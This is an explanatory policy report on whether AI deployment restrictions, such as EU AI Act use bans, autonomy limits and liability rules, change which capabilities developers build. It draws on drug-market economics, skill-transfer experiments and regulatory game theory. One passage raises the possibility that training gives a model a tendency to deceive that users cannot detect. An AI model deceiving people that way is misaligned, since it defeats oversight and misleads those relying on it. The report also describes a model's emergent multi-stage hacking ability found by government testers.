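# Can restrictions on where AI is deployed shape which capabilities get built?

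## What counts as a deployment restriction, and what it could change

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) while a company is building a system, or regulate what people do with it afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does both. Under the Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to *Scope and objectives*, a European Commission guide to the law. These duties apply however customers later use the model.

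A newer part of the Act concerns use and, since 2 December 2026, has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An explanatory clause in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to make or alter images. A company may therefore train a model that could produce such pictures, but may not put it on the market if it is meant to produce them, or if users can predictably get it to produce them and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

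The ban on intimate images is a deployment restriction, which is a rule on who may use an AI system, where, or how. Such rules don't formally limit what laboratories may develop, but it is much less clear whether they influence what laboratories choose to build. A legislature may be content with a capability that exists and goes unused. If it would rather nobody built the capability, it has to rely on developers to stop in response to a rule that doesn't require them to.

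A capability here is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability, whether or not anyone is allowed to use it. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. If the developer then adds a filter that blocks requests to find vulnerabilities, customers lose access to the capability, but the underlying model still has it.

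Development is everything a company does to produce an AI system, from gathering data through training to testing. Deployment starts when someone makes the system available for use. The EU AI Act calls the company that makes a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer", and one company can be both. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a developer that uses its own model only inside the company.

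A developer trains a general-purpose model once, and people then use it for many tasks. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of model with the older task-specific kind. A developer builds a task-specific system for one job, such as screening tenants, by training it on past cases with known outcomes. A general-purpose language model learns by predicting missing words in enormous amounts of text, and can then help with a loan decision, a children's story or a legal document. A ban on one use can therefore remove the whole market for a task-specific system, but only one of many uses for a general-purpose model.

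Development and deployment are less clearly separate than these definitions suggest. The European Union lists data cleaning and refusal training (teaching a model to turn down certain requests) among the safeguards against intimate images. Developers do both before release, so even this rule on use affects training to some extent.

### Three kinds of restriction

A use ban forbids AI in a named task or sector. For example, EU employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons (European Commission, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025).

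An autonomy limit restricts what a system may do without a human deciding or standing ready to intervene. For example, from December 2027, banks in the EU that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness will have to assign a suitably equipped person to oversee the system. The EU postponed this requirement from August 2026, largely because the technical standards were late.

Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm and what a claimant must prove. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages from a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

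Liability is the least natural fit for the label "restriction" because it forbids nothing. It belongs with the others because the developer pays only after someone has used the system and harm has followed. SB 1047 is also an example of how the types mix in practice. Its final version covered only developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and whether those developers paid depended on harm.

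Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, divide the regulator's options a little differently, into bans on use or research, withdrawal of a product after release, and liability. They argue that any of these can in principle align a company's incentives with the public's. Which works best depends on how much the regulator knows about the risks and benefits at the time, which may be very little for a new technology. For example, the first draft of the EU AI Act, from 2021, was over 100 pages long and did not contain the phrase "large language model".

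### Four possible results

Suppose a company has been developing software that reads employees' moods from their faces, and the EU's ban removes its European customers. The company may drop the capability. It may redirect the work to a permitted use, such as monitoring pilot fatigue, which the Commission cites as lawful. Someone else may build the capability in a country or at a company that the ban does not reach. Or the company may still build a model that can read moods, but block customers from using that ability.

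All four would look much the same to a European employer, who could no longer buy the product. Telling them apart takes other evidence.

| Result | Observation that would point to it | What an observer could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Spending and hiring for the task fall everywhere, and new models fail at it even when testers switch off the safeguards | A capability that the developer has and does not sell |
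| Redirected | Staff and money move to the permitted product, which performs poorly at the banned task | Relabelling, where the "new" product still does the banned task well |
| Built elsewhere | Work shrinks where the rule applies and grows by a similar amount where it does not | Growth abroad that would have happened without the rule |
| Built anyway and held back | Testers find the capability once they remove filters and refusals, or it goes on sale soon after the rule lapses | A capability that came with general training and that nobody set out to build |

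"Dropped" and "held back" are probably the hardest pair to tell apart. Sales figures can't distinguish them, so someone has to test the model with its safeguards off. For a closed model, that is usually the developer or an evaluator given access by the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves.

Each row also needs a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. A natural choice is a similar task that remains legal. For example, the effect of a ban on reading moods could be estimated by comparing progress in that research with progress in detecting fatigue. However, if the ban led researchers to switch from moods to fatigue, fatigue research would speed up, and the gap between the two would overstate how much effort the ban had removed.

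Whether a result counts as success depends on the rule's purpose. The ban on intimate images allows a general image generator to stay on sale as long as its safeguards hold the capability back. Someone who wanted the capability not to exist would consider this a failure.

### The argument over regulating use

Much of the support for regulating use rests on the belief that it leaves development free. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes this case for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Perault argues that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Similarly, US lawmakers left the internet's basic protocols alone and held websites and users to account. Perault also argues that rules about model training protect incumbents, because a large company can assign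 dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply and a start-up cannot. In his view, such rules don't protect consumers directly either, since fraud is already illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses.

The hammer comparison is weak here because it overlooks how much a restriction can reduce a maker's sales. A law against assault barely reduces hammer sales, since hammer makers have so many harmless customers. But a company whose only product reads workers' moods could lose much of its market if the law forbids employers to use it.

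The same preference has reached US federal policy. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) describes a four-page White House framework, published in March 2026, that recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The framework has no legal force of its own. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), states could still enforce their general laws against AI developers and users but could not regulate AI development. They could also no longer penalise developers for unlawful acts by third parties, which would remove one form of liability.

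Wang and colleagues also want rules to target uses and impacts, but for a reason other than sparing developers. They argue that regulators can base rules for general-purpose models on little besides technical properties such as size and training computation. These are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm, which depends on what people do with the model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, disputes the factual premise that rules on use leave development free. It argues that such rules can burden development indirectly. Businesses that want to use AI face compliance costs, so some decide not to use it, and the developer loses those sales.

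Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI made a decision with a "material impact" on someone's access to work, credit, insurance and the like. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that, on their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill never took effect, so this prediction from its text shows how the burden could arise but not how large it would be.

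Ball and Ramakrishnan also object on safety grounds. A tendency to deceive, for instance, would arise during training, and a model's users could hardly detect or fix it. The two would rather regulate the largest developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that rules on use might steer development, but other people want such rules for that reason. Bryan and Teodoridis describe the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that companies, left to themselves, put too much effort into replacing workers because the wider social benefit of wages does not appear in their accounts. If the market already pushes research in a poor direction, a rule that makes some uses less profitable could counteract that. Acemoglu and Lensman add a theoretical argument about timing. Where harms are irreversible and likely to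 strike many sectors together, and the government cannot set a separate tax for each industry, it may do best to keep AI out of high-risk sectors until experience in safer ones has shown that the harms are unlikely. This is an argument for learning before adopting, and it would hold even if research did not change course.

Bryan and Teodoridis are wary of steering research. They point to US nuclear regulators, who by 1962 accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The industry settled on light-water reactors, which even then did not look like the best design for safety or efficiency. The rules had helped steer research in a poor direction. Because regulators know so little early on, Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms and otherwise lean towards liability.

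Like the advocates of steering, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect rules on AI use to impose costs on developers. But those costs steer development only if they make one capability less profitable relative to the others. A rule like HB 1709, which raises costs across almost every serious use, might shrink research without changing its direction.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service, according to the text as amended in 2026 (*Article 2 Scope*). It separately excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. The pre-release exemption benefits commercial laboratories as well as universities, because it extends to what artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* calls "product-oriented research". The European Commission accepts that developers may therefore experiment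 during research with manipulative techniques that the Act would forbid in a consumer product.

The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a town that wants to try live facial recognition on volunteers in the street during carnival has to follow the Act. Pistillo points out that developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk over the model's whole life, including before release. Those duties concern dangers such as weapons development and large-scale cyberattacks, and have little effect on whether anyone builds software to read employees' moods.

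The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same system to an intelligence agency and to the police has to comply. National security can be hard to separate from ordinary public security. According to Verfassungsblog, this is likely to cause legal uncertainty.

Because the Act exempts research, a ban can affect a developer's research budget only through the revenue the developer expects to lose or the penalties it expects to pay. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. How far research then shifts depends on how closely it follows expected revenue.

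Some bans affect developers only by reducing their revenue. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places applies only to use, so a developer does not break it by selling the software. Police may still use such systems in exceptional cases, such as searching for an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack, if national law allows it. The Act also does not restrict sales to armies, intelligence agencies, or customers abroad whose use has no connection with the EU. The developer therefore loses only the revenue from routine police contracts in Europe.

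## How a rule on use changes what research is worth

A company deciding whether to fund a research project weighs what the product should earn against what the remaining work will cost. A ban on some uses takes away customers without reducing that cost. The project's expected return falls, and the company may decide that its researchers would bring in more money working on something else.

Suppose a start-up expects its mood-reading software to earn €100 million, of which €80 million would come from uses that a proposed ban forbids. It puts the chance that the ban takes effect and customers obey it at 90%. Its expected loss is therefore €72 million, which leaves €28 million. If finishing the software would cost €40 million, the project is no longer worth funding. A rival that has already done most of the work and needs only another €10 million would carry on. Bans should therefore have most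 effect on research that has barely begun.

Across a whole field of such projects, some stop and others survive. A simple formula for the overall effect is:

new research effort ÷ old research effort = (1 − s·q)^e

Here s is the share of expected revenue that comes from restricted uses, and q is the probability that the rule binds. The exponent e is the market-size elasticity, the percentage change in research effort that follows a 1% change in expected revenue. In the start-up's field, s = 0.8 and q = 0.9, so expected revenue falls to 28% of its old level. Research effort then falls by 72% if e is 1, but by only about 27% if e is 0.25. These values are illustrative.

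The probability q accounts for doubts about whether the rule will pass, survive in court, cover the product and be enforced. SB 1047 and HB 1709 never became law, but a developer planning a product while lawmakers were debating them had reason to give them some weight. A ban already in force may have a low q if regulators rarely check compliance.

How long the rule lasts affects s, which should be a share of revenue over the product's whole life. Suppose a product would sell steadily for 20 years, and a company values each year's revenue 5% less than the previous year's. The first five years then account for about 35% of the total value. If a ban covers 80% of the market but lapses after five years, s is about 0.28 instead of 0.8. With q still at 0.9, effort falls by 25% if e is 1 and by 7% if e is 0.25. If the product would go out of date within five years, s stays at 0.8, and AI products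 may be closer to this case than medicines are.

The formula leaves out penalties. For a large company, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act could far exceed what a single product earns, so the company might drop a product even if it thought the ban probably did not apply.

### How closely research follows revenue

The best measurements of e come from medicines, because researchers can count sales and new products disease by disease. A successful drug creates its own revenue, so a large market may be the result of innovation rather than its cause. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. They found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to 4–6% more new drugs of that type.

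As the baby-boom generation aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, for reasons unrelated to progress in pharmaceutical research. Acemoglu and Linn compared these shifts with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved over about 30 years. Approvals responded to market size. Part of that response came from generics, which are copies of drugs no longer under patent, but approvals of new drugs also responded strongly. A drug typically takes 10–15 years to get from research to approval, and the timing of approvals suggests that companies doing research anticipated changes in the market by 10–20 years.

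*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found a much weaker response. In its preferred estimate, a 1% increase in expected revenue led to 0.23% more new drugs, or about one more drug for every $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

Dubois and colleagues used sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient. To separate cause from effect, they used only the part of revenue predictable from population, deaths from each group of diseases and national income. Their estimate of 0.23 is an average across groups of diseases, and it drops to about 0.10 when they assume that every group responds equally.

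Much of the gap between 4 and 0.23 comes from a difference in units. Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4 is for potential market, which is what sales would be if the number and income of people in each age group changed but their habits of drug use did not. Using another data source, they estimated that a 1% rise in potential market goes with a rise of about 4% in actual sales. Dividing their elasticity by this 4 gives an elasticity of roughly 1 for actual sales. Dubois and colleagues treat the original 4 as a response to revenue, and call it implausible because it would mean that each further innovation gets cheaper. That objection is much weaker against an elasticity of 1.

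The two studies' results still differ by a factor of four. Acemoglu and Linn count the revenue of every drug on sale in a category at the time, as if a new drug could capture the whole market. Dubois and colleagues count what the drugs launched in a given period earn over their lifetimes, because several drugs for the same disease sell side by side. The studies also cover different countries and years. Dubois and colleagues suspect that drug research has become harder as companies use up the easier discoveries and approval costs rise, which would weaken the response in more recent data.

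Both studies count finished drugs, but e in the formula concerns research effort. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, effort could respond more strongly than the number of drugs does. Dubois and colleagues cite a study by Blume-Kohout and Sood of Medicare Part D, a US programme that subsidises prescriptions for elderly and disabled people. In that study, a 1% larger market led to 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials, though some of the increase may reflect companies' extra cash.

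The table applies these estimates to two cases: a developer that expects to lose a tenth of its revenue, and the start-up above.

| Elasticity | Source | Fall in effort if expected revenue falls 10% | Fall in effort if expected revenue falls 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Dubois and colleagues, same response for all diseases | 1% | 12% |
| 0.23 | Dubois and colleagues, average across diseases | 2% | 25% |
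| 0.5 | Typical of earlier studies, according to Dubois and colleagues | 5% | 47% |
| 1 | Acemoglu and Linn, converted to actual sales | 10% | 72% |
| 2.8 | Blume-Kohout and Sood, early-stage trials | 26% | 97% |

The right-hand column is a large extrapolation from the evidence. The estimates come mostly from gradual changes in markets, whereas a ban could remove most of a market at once. There are theoretical reasons why the response to a ban could be either milder or sharper than the column shows.

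The milder case comes from a model by Dubois and colleagues in which each drug suits some patients better than others. Companies enter until the last one just covers its costs. The number of drugs is then √(mt/2K), where m is potential demand, K is the fixed cost of developing a drug and t measures how much patients differ in what suits them. Four times the demand supports only twice as many drugs, because competition lowers prices. If a ban reduced demand, some companies would leave, and those that stayed would face less competition for the remaining customers. Losing 72% of demand would remove 47% of the products.

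In Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research, research stops entirely if profits fall far enough. The owner of the best drug for a disease earns a profit π each year until someone invents a better one. Each dollar of research produces better drugs at a rate k, and companies enter until a dollar of research is worth exactly a dollar. Better drugs then arrive at a rate of kπ − r, where r is the interest rate. If r is 5% and kπ is 25%, the rate is 20% a year, or one better drug every five years on average. If a ban takes away 80% of the profit, kπ falls to 5%, the same as r, and research stops.

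### Which companies give up

Generic competition is a closer parallel to a ban, because it makes a line of research less profitable. In *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014) studied its spread in the United States between 1998 and 2010. For each company and each type of drug, they compared the amount of generic competition with the number of new compounds the company began to develop.

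A 10% increase in generic competition led a company to start about 6.7% fewer drugs in that market. Other methods gave figures from about 3% to nearly 14%. For whole markets the fall was only about 1.1%, perhaps because other companies took up some of the work. These numbers are not values for e, because 10% more generic competition is not the same as 10% less revenue. Branstetter and colleagues also found that companies mainly cut back on early-stage research, as the example of the start-up and its rival would suggest. Once a drug had reached the later clinical trials, companies tended to finish developing it.

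Drug development as a whole did not shrink. Companies shifted their research to diseases with fewer generics and to biologics, complex large-molecule drugs for which US law at the time had no simplified route for approving copies. Sometimes this meant developing a different kind of product for the same patients.

Generic drugs are an imperfect parallel to a ban. They lower prices, but they also leave fewer patients without a good treatment, which is a separate reason to work on something else. A ban leaves customers' demand unmet, so a company might have more reason to keep the capability ready.

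Matt Clancy's *How to Impede Technological Progress*, a review of research on slowing innovation, reports that a typical company in the generics study sharply cut its early-stage research. A company in the top quarter for recent product launches in the same market made no detectable cut.

Clancy reports a similar pattern in work by Gross (2023) on patent secrecy in the Second World War. The secrecy policy was closer to a ban on use. The US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if the invention mattered to national defence. The applicant could still sell it to the US government, but could hardly commercialise it otherwise. The office issued these orders for about one application in 25, and the government lifted most of them when the war ended.

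Gross first checked that the secrecy orders had worked by searching the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of the chemical terms in the company's public patents appeared in the catalogues, but essentially none of the terms found only in its secret patents did. After the war, firms that had received more secrecy orders patented less in the affected technologies, although most were free to sell their inventions again. The entire effect came from new firms and firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940. Large established firms showed no lasting change.

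A temporary restriction can therefore have a lasting effect on who works in a field. Patents are an imperfect measure, though, because a small firm that had once lost control of an invention might have continued its research but stopped filing for patents.

If AI follows the same pattern, a ban would drive out start-ups and weaker developers first and leave the strongest ones working. That could still slow the field down, but it would do little to prevent anyone from building the capability, since the remaining developers would be the ones most likely to succeed.

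### Stopping research or steering its results

Companies can often put a discovery to more than one use, and a penalty may change the use without stopping the research. *Incentives to Innovate and Social Harm*, by Immordino, Pagano and Polo, distinguishes two effects of a penalty for harmful use. The penalty lowers the profit a company can expect from innovating (average deterrence) and guides how the company uses an innovation once it exists (marginal deterrence).

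The same penalty can change how a company uses a discovery or stop the research altogether, depending on what the research costs. In a hypothetical example, a discovery would earn €10 million in a harmful use or €6 million in a harmless one. An expected penalty of €5 million reduces the value of the harmful use to €5 million, so the company prefers the harmless one. If the research costs €4 million, the company still does it, and the penalty changes only how it uses the result. If the research costs €7 million, the company would have done it without the penalty but now does not.

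The example also shows how to calculate s. The company can replace €6 million of the €10 million it earns from the harmful use with lawful sales, so it loses only €4 million and s is 0.4. A developer whose model serves many markets may be able to replace far more.

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate images relies on marginal deterrence. Whether it is also worth discouraging the research depends on how likely the innovation is to do harm. Immordino and colleagues find that policy should become stricter as that probability rises, moving from no intervention to penalties, then to lenient and finally strict authorisation, where companies need permission. If there were no research to protect, authorisation alone would always be the best policy.

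### Why a ban can cost more than liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, considers what a government should do when it does not yet know whether a technology is harmful. The model has two competing versions of a general-purpose technology, A and B. Half the sectors are better suited to A and half to B. A fixed number of scientists divide their effort between the two versions over two periods, and each success raises a version's value by one step. Each version has the same probability, at most one half, of turning out to be harmful. Without regulation, scientists and businesses ignore this risk.

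Gans focuses on moderate harms. If each research step adds 10 in value and the harm subtracts 15, a harmful version produces a net loss of 5 after one step and a net gain of 5 after two. Further research can therefore make a harmful technology worth having without reducing the harm.

The other important assumption is that people learn about harm only by using the technology. Suppose A has a 40% chance of being harmful. If half the sectors use A for a period and no harm appears, Gans's formula lowers the chance to 25%. The chance falls to zero if every sector uses it without harm, and stays at 40% if nobody uses it.

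Now suppose businesses adopt A and discover it is harmful. If the government bans its use, nobody can earn anything by improving it, so all the scientists move to B. In this model, a ban on research into A would also move all the scientists to B, but it is the worse policy because it lets businesses keep using the harmful version they already have.

When research shifts from A to B, sectors suited to A lose the chance of an improved A whose benefits would exceed its harm, and B may turn out to be harmful too. If the government already knows that both versions are harmful and bans both, research stops entirely.

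A tax equal to the harm keeps these possibilities open. Businesses avoid A after one step and adopt it after two, so some scientists may still find it worth improving. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because it also affects B. Gans assumes that the government taxes only a technology it knows to be harmful, but under liability, businesses consider when choosing B that they will have to pay if it later does harm.

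The ranking depends on the size of the harm. If the harm exceeds the value of even a version that has advanced two steps, no amount of research in the model makes the technology worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban is then stronger. Liability also works less well when the people responsible cannot pay. They can lose no more than they gained from the technology, so liability for a large harm may not deter them enough.

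Bans have another problem in Gans's model that bears directly on q. If scientists kept improving A during the ban and reached the second step, the government would have good reason to lift the ban. Scientists who foresaw this might keep working on A. Gans sets this possibility aside by assuming that the government sticks to its policy. A real developer might well continue the research on the chance that it won't, especially if doing so costs little.

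Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, are less enthusiastic about liability. In their model, companies learn from tests before launch and from use afterwards. They compare liability with a regulator's power to withdraw a product, and set both so that the product leaves the market at the same point. Liability reduces the company's expected profit more, which weakens its reason to start experimenting. They would therefore drop liability where society would gain far more than the company, as with a vaccine in a pandemic.

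### Learning before use or through use

Acemoglu and Lensman, who favour slower adoption and limits on high-risk sectors, make a different assumption about learning. As Gans describes their model, learning can be passive, meaning that evidence about harm can arrive without wide adoption, perhaps from research. A government that delays adoption then learns more about the danger and avoids harm in the meantime. But if only use reveals harm, the government learns nothing during the delay, and people go without the benefits.

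Gans agrees that learning in the laboratory would be a reason for caution about adoption and for more research aimed at finding harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main case, unlike in Gans's model, harm increases in proportion to the technology's quality, so improving a harmful technology never makes it worth using. They also worry that adoption will be hard to reverse, whereas businesses in Gans's model can switch freely between periods.

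Neither assumption about learning always holds for AI. Before any customer has access to a model, a laboratory can test whether it finds software vulnerabilities. The effect of automated screening on who gets hired is much harder to see until employers have used it for a while.

Limits by sector are a possible compromise, since low-risk sectors would still produce some evidence. On Gans's formula, trouble-free use by half the economy lowers the estimated chance of harm from 40% to 25%. But Gans assumes that a technology is either harmful everywhere or harmless everywhere. If harm differs between sectors, years of trouble-free AI in customer service may be weak evidence about the safety of AI that decides who gets a loan.

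## Why general-purpose models weaken the effect

In the earlier example, a ban cut €72 million from the €100 million a start-up expected to earn from mood-reading software, so the project was no longer worth funding. A large developer might expect €1.6 billion from a general-purpose model, including €80 million from uses that the same ban forbids. With the same 90% chance that the ban binds, the developer also expects to lose €72 million, but that is only 4.5% of its expected revenue, and it still needs the model for its other customers.

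In the formula for research effort, s is now 0.05 and q is still 0.9. Effort falls by 4.5% if the market-size elasticity e is 1, and by about 1% if e is 0.25, compared with 72% and 27% for the start-up's field.

If a ban makes it pointless to adapt a general-purpose model for one use, companies save the cost of that adaptation but not the cost of developing the model. Wang and colleagues note that developers of task-specific AI usually rebuild a model from scratch for a new task. A general-purpose model needs only fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and whoever does it need not know how the developer built the original.

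A 4.5% loss could still matter to a developer that barely expects to cover the cost of its next training run. But if the developer cancelled the run, the new model wouldn't be available for any of the permitted uses either. The ban would have reduced AI research in general without steering it away from the banned use.

### Which layers a sector rule can change

The 4.5% is an average over all the developer's research, including work that serves every customer and work that serves a single sector, where s may be close to 1. The table shows what might happen at each of five layers of a system if a country banned AI from writing or summarising doctors' notes.

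| Layer | What companies do there | Likely effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Train the shared model on text of every kind | Almost none, since medical text also helps the model answer patients' questions |
| Later training for particular skills | Give the model practice tasks and reinforce what works | Small. General practice in summarising continues, but the developer may drop tasks based on doctors' notes |
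| Specialist data | Collect and label examples from one field | Large. Companies stop paying doctors to write and correct sample notes |
| Tools and surrounding software | Connect the model to other systems | Large for links to hospital records, none for web search |
| Final product | Test, package and sell the system | Largest. Nobody runs clinical trials of a product that hospitals may not use |

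The effect is hardest to predict at the skill-training layer, because a developer can sometimes add or omit one skill without much effect on the others. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, includes a separate stage for coding agents, models that do programming work over many steps. The stage used about 4,000 tasks and raised the model's two coding-agent scores by 1.4 and 2.2 points. Scores for following instructions and for competition maths fell by less than half a point.

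This kind of training is also expensive for its size, because the developer has to run software tests to score each attempt, which can take hundreds of steps. The *Rufus-Air* team left about 10,000 further tasks unused. If a skill needs such expensive training and only one sector would pay for it, a ban gives the developer a good reason to skip it.

Companies other than the model's developer often do the work in the lower rows of the table. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the developers of large models are unlikely to have the capacity or sector knowledge to adapt them for every use. Smaller companies fine-tune the models or build software around them. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' notes. The model's developer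 decides on training, general testing and safeguards, while the medical software company decides on clinical testing, fine-tuning, human review and monitoring for errors.

A sector ban can therefore put an application company out of business while barely affecting the model's maker. The capability can also remain easy to build. If the ban lapsed after five years, a new company would start from a base model that customers in other sectors had paid for, and might need only a few thousand practice tasks and some links to hospital software. A test of the base model during the ban could show poor performance on doctors' notes but give little indication of how soon someone could fix that.

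### How skills carry over from permitted work

A model can also become good at a restricted task without being trained for it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that these skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

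The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and found it an improvement over earlier leading models. When testers gave it access to vulnerable networks and directed it to attack them, it could carry out multi-stage attacks. Anthropic had given the model no security training, so a law against using AI for hacking would not have led the company to drop any.

Hacking is unusually close to ordinary programming, so this case may overstate how much permitted work usually helps with restricted work. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of work that are less alike. They trained an open model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, none of them software engineering. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming problems, rose by 5.8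 percentage points to about 26%.

The office tasks could not have taught the model much about code. Ritchie and colleagues think it learned to choose sensible intermediate goals, keep track of information, remember the overall request and check the result. For example, the share of programming attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The researchers did not isolate which feature of the office tasks was responsible, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

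In a second experiment, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a stronger open model on 1,700 coding tasks and found gains on all six outside benchmarks they tried. One benchmark requires building complete software systems, with time limits of up to ten hours, and nothing in the training was comparable in length or scope. The model completed one of that benchmark's 20 tasks before training and five afterward. That is a small sample from a single run, but the improvement across all six benchmarks combined was statistically significant. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learned "a way of finishing work".

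Both experiments come from Surge AI, which sells training tasks and would benefit if developers believed that such tasks had wide effects. Independent researchers have reported much less transfer, though mostly with smaller models and shorter problems. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement training, in which a model attempts tasks and whatever scores well is strengthened. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects. Some models gained or lost more than 20 points outside their training subjects.

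Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. The copy trained on maths also improved at code, but both it and the copy trained on code got worse at questions that depend on knowledge of fields such as law, finance and medicine. One of the 18 existing models, which had been trained on finance, lost accuracy on medical and legal questions.

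Studies disagree about how training on maths affects a model's other skills, even coding. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that maths training barely helped with code or science, and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training helped with puzzles but often harmed coding.

Pretraining may account for some of this variation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a model got better at maths, code and science when trained on other subjects, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic, simulation and tables. The paper attributes this difference to pretraining, which had already given the model deep knowledge of maths, code and science that almost any later training could draw out. Even in maths and code, though, scores on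 the hardest tests improved much less without direct training.

Developers can also pass on skills by having a small model learn from a stronger one. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model trained on code or science questions with a teacher model's guidance generally improved at maths, though none of the questions were about maths. A company that removed a restricted subject from its training questions might therefore still pass on some of the teacher's ability in that subject.

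How much a ban can achieve depends heavily on how much permitted training improves the restricted task. Suppose a developer spends ten times as many hours training on permitted tasks as on a restricted one, and each permitted hour helps the restricted task a tenth as much as an hour of direct training. Half the progress on the restricted task then comes from permitted training and continues even if the ban ends all direct training. If each permitted hour helps only a hundredth as much, about 9% of the progress continues.

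Current evidence suggests that a sector ban is least effective against capabilities that resemble programming or mainly involve completing long tasks. It is probably more effective against those that need scarce specialist data, such as reading an unusual kind of medical scan. The evidence that skills don't transfer between fields is older, and the newest experiments trained models on the long, many-step tasks that companies now want AI to do, so it would be unwise to rely on the low estimates of transfer from 2025.

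### How a weak rule can make the shared model less safe

Rules on one sector could harm a general-purpose model even if that sector matters little to the model's maker. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) describes one way this could happen. In the paper's game, a generalist company builds a model, a specialist company adapts it for a market, and the two share the revenue. Each can invest in safety and in performance, and customers pay more for greater safety and better performance. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

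An earlier version, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), includes a simpler game that involves only safety. The generalist first raises safety from zero to g, at a cost of g². The specialist then raises it to a final level f, at a cost of (f − g)². The product earns f, which the two companies split equally here.

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. This brings safety to 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

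Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the product's existing level of 0.50. Because the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the generalist does, the generalist can do no safety work, spend nothing and earn 0.245 instead of 0.1875. The specialist then has to do all the safety work, which leaves it a profit of about 0.005. That is still better than leaving the market, so it complies, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

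With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by carrying on as before. Above 0.5, the specialist would lose money if it did all the work, so the generalist has to contribute and safety rises. The drop in safety does not depend on a fixed split of revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies renegotiate their shares once they know the rule, and safety still ends at 0.49.

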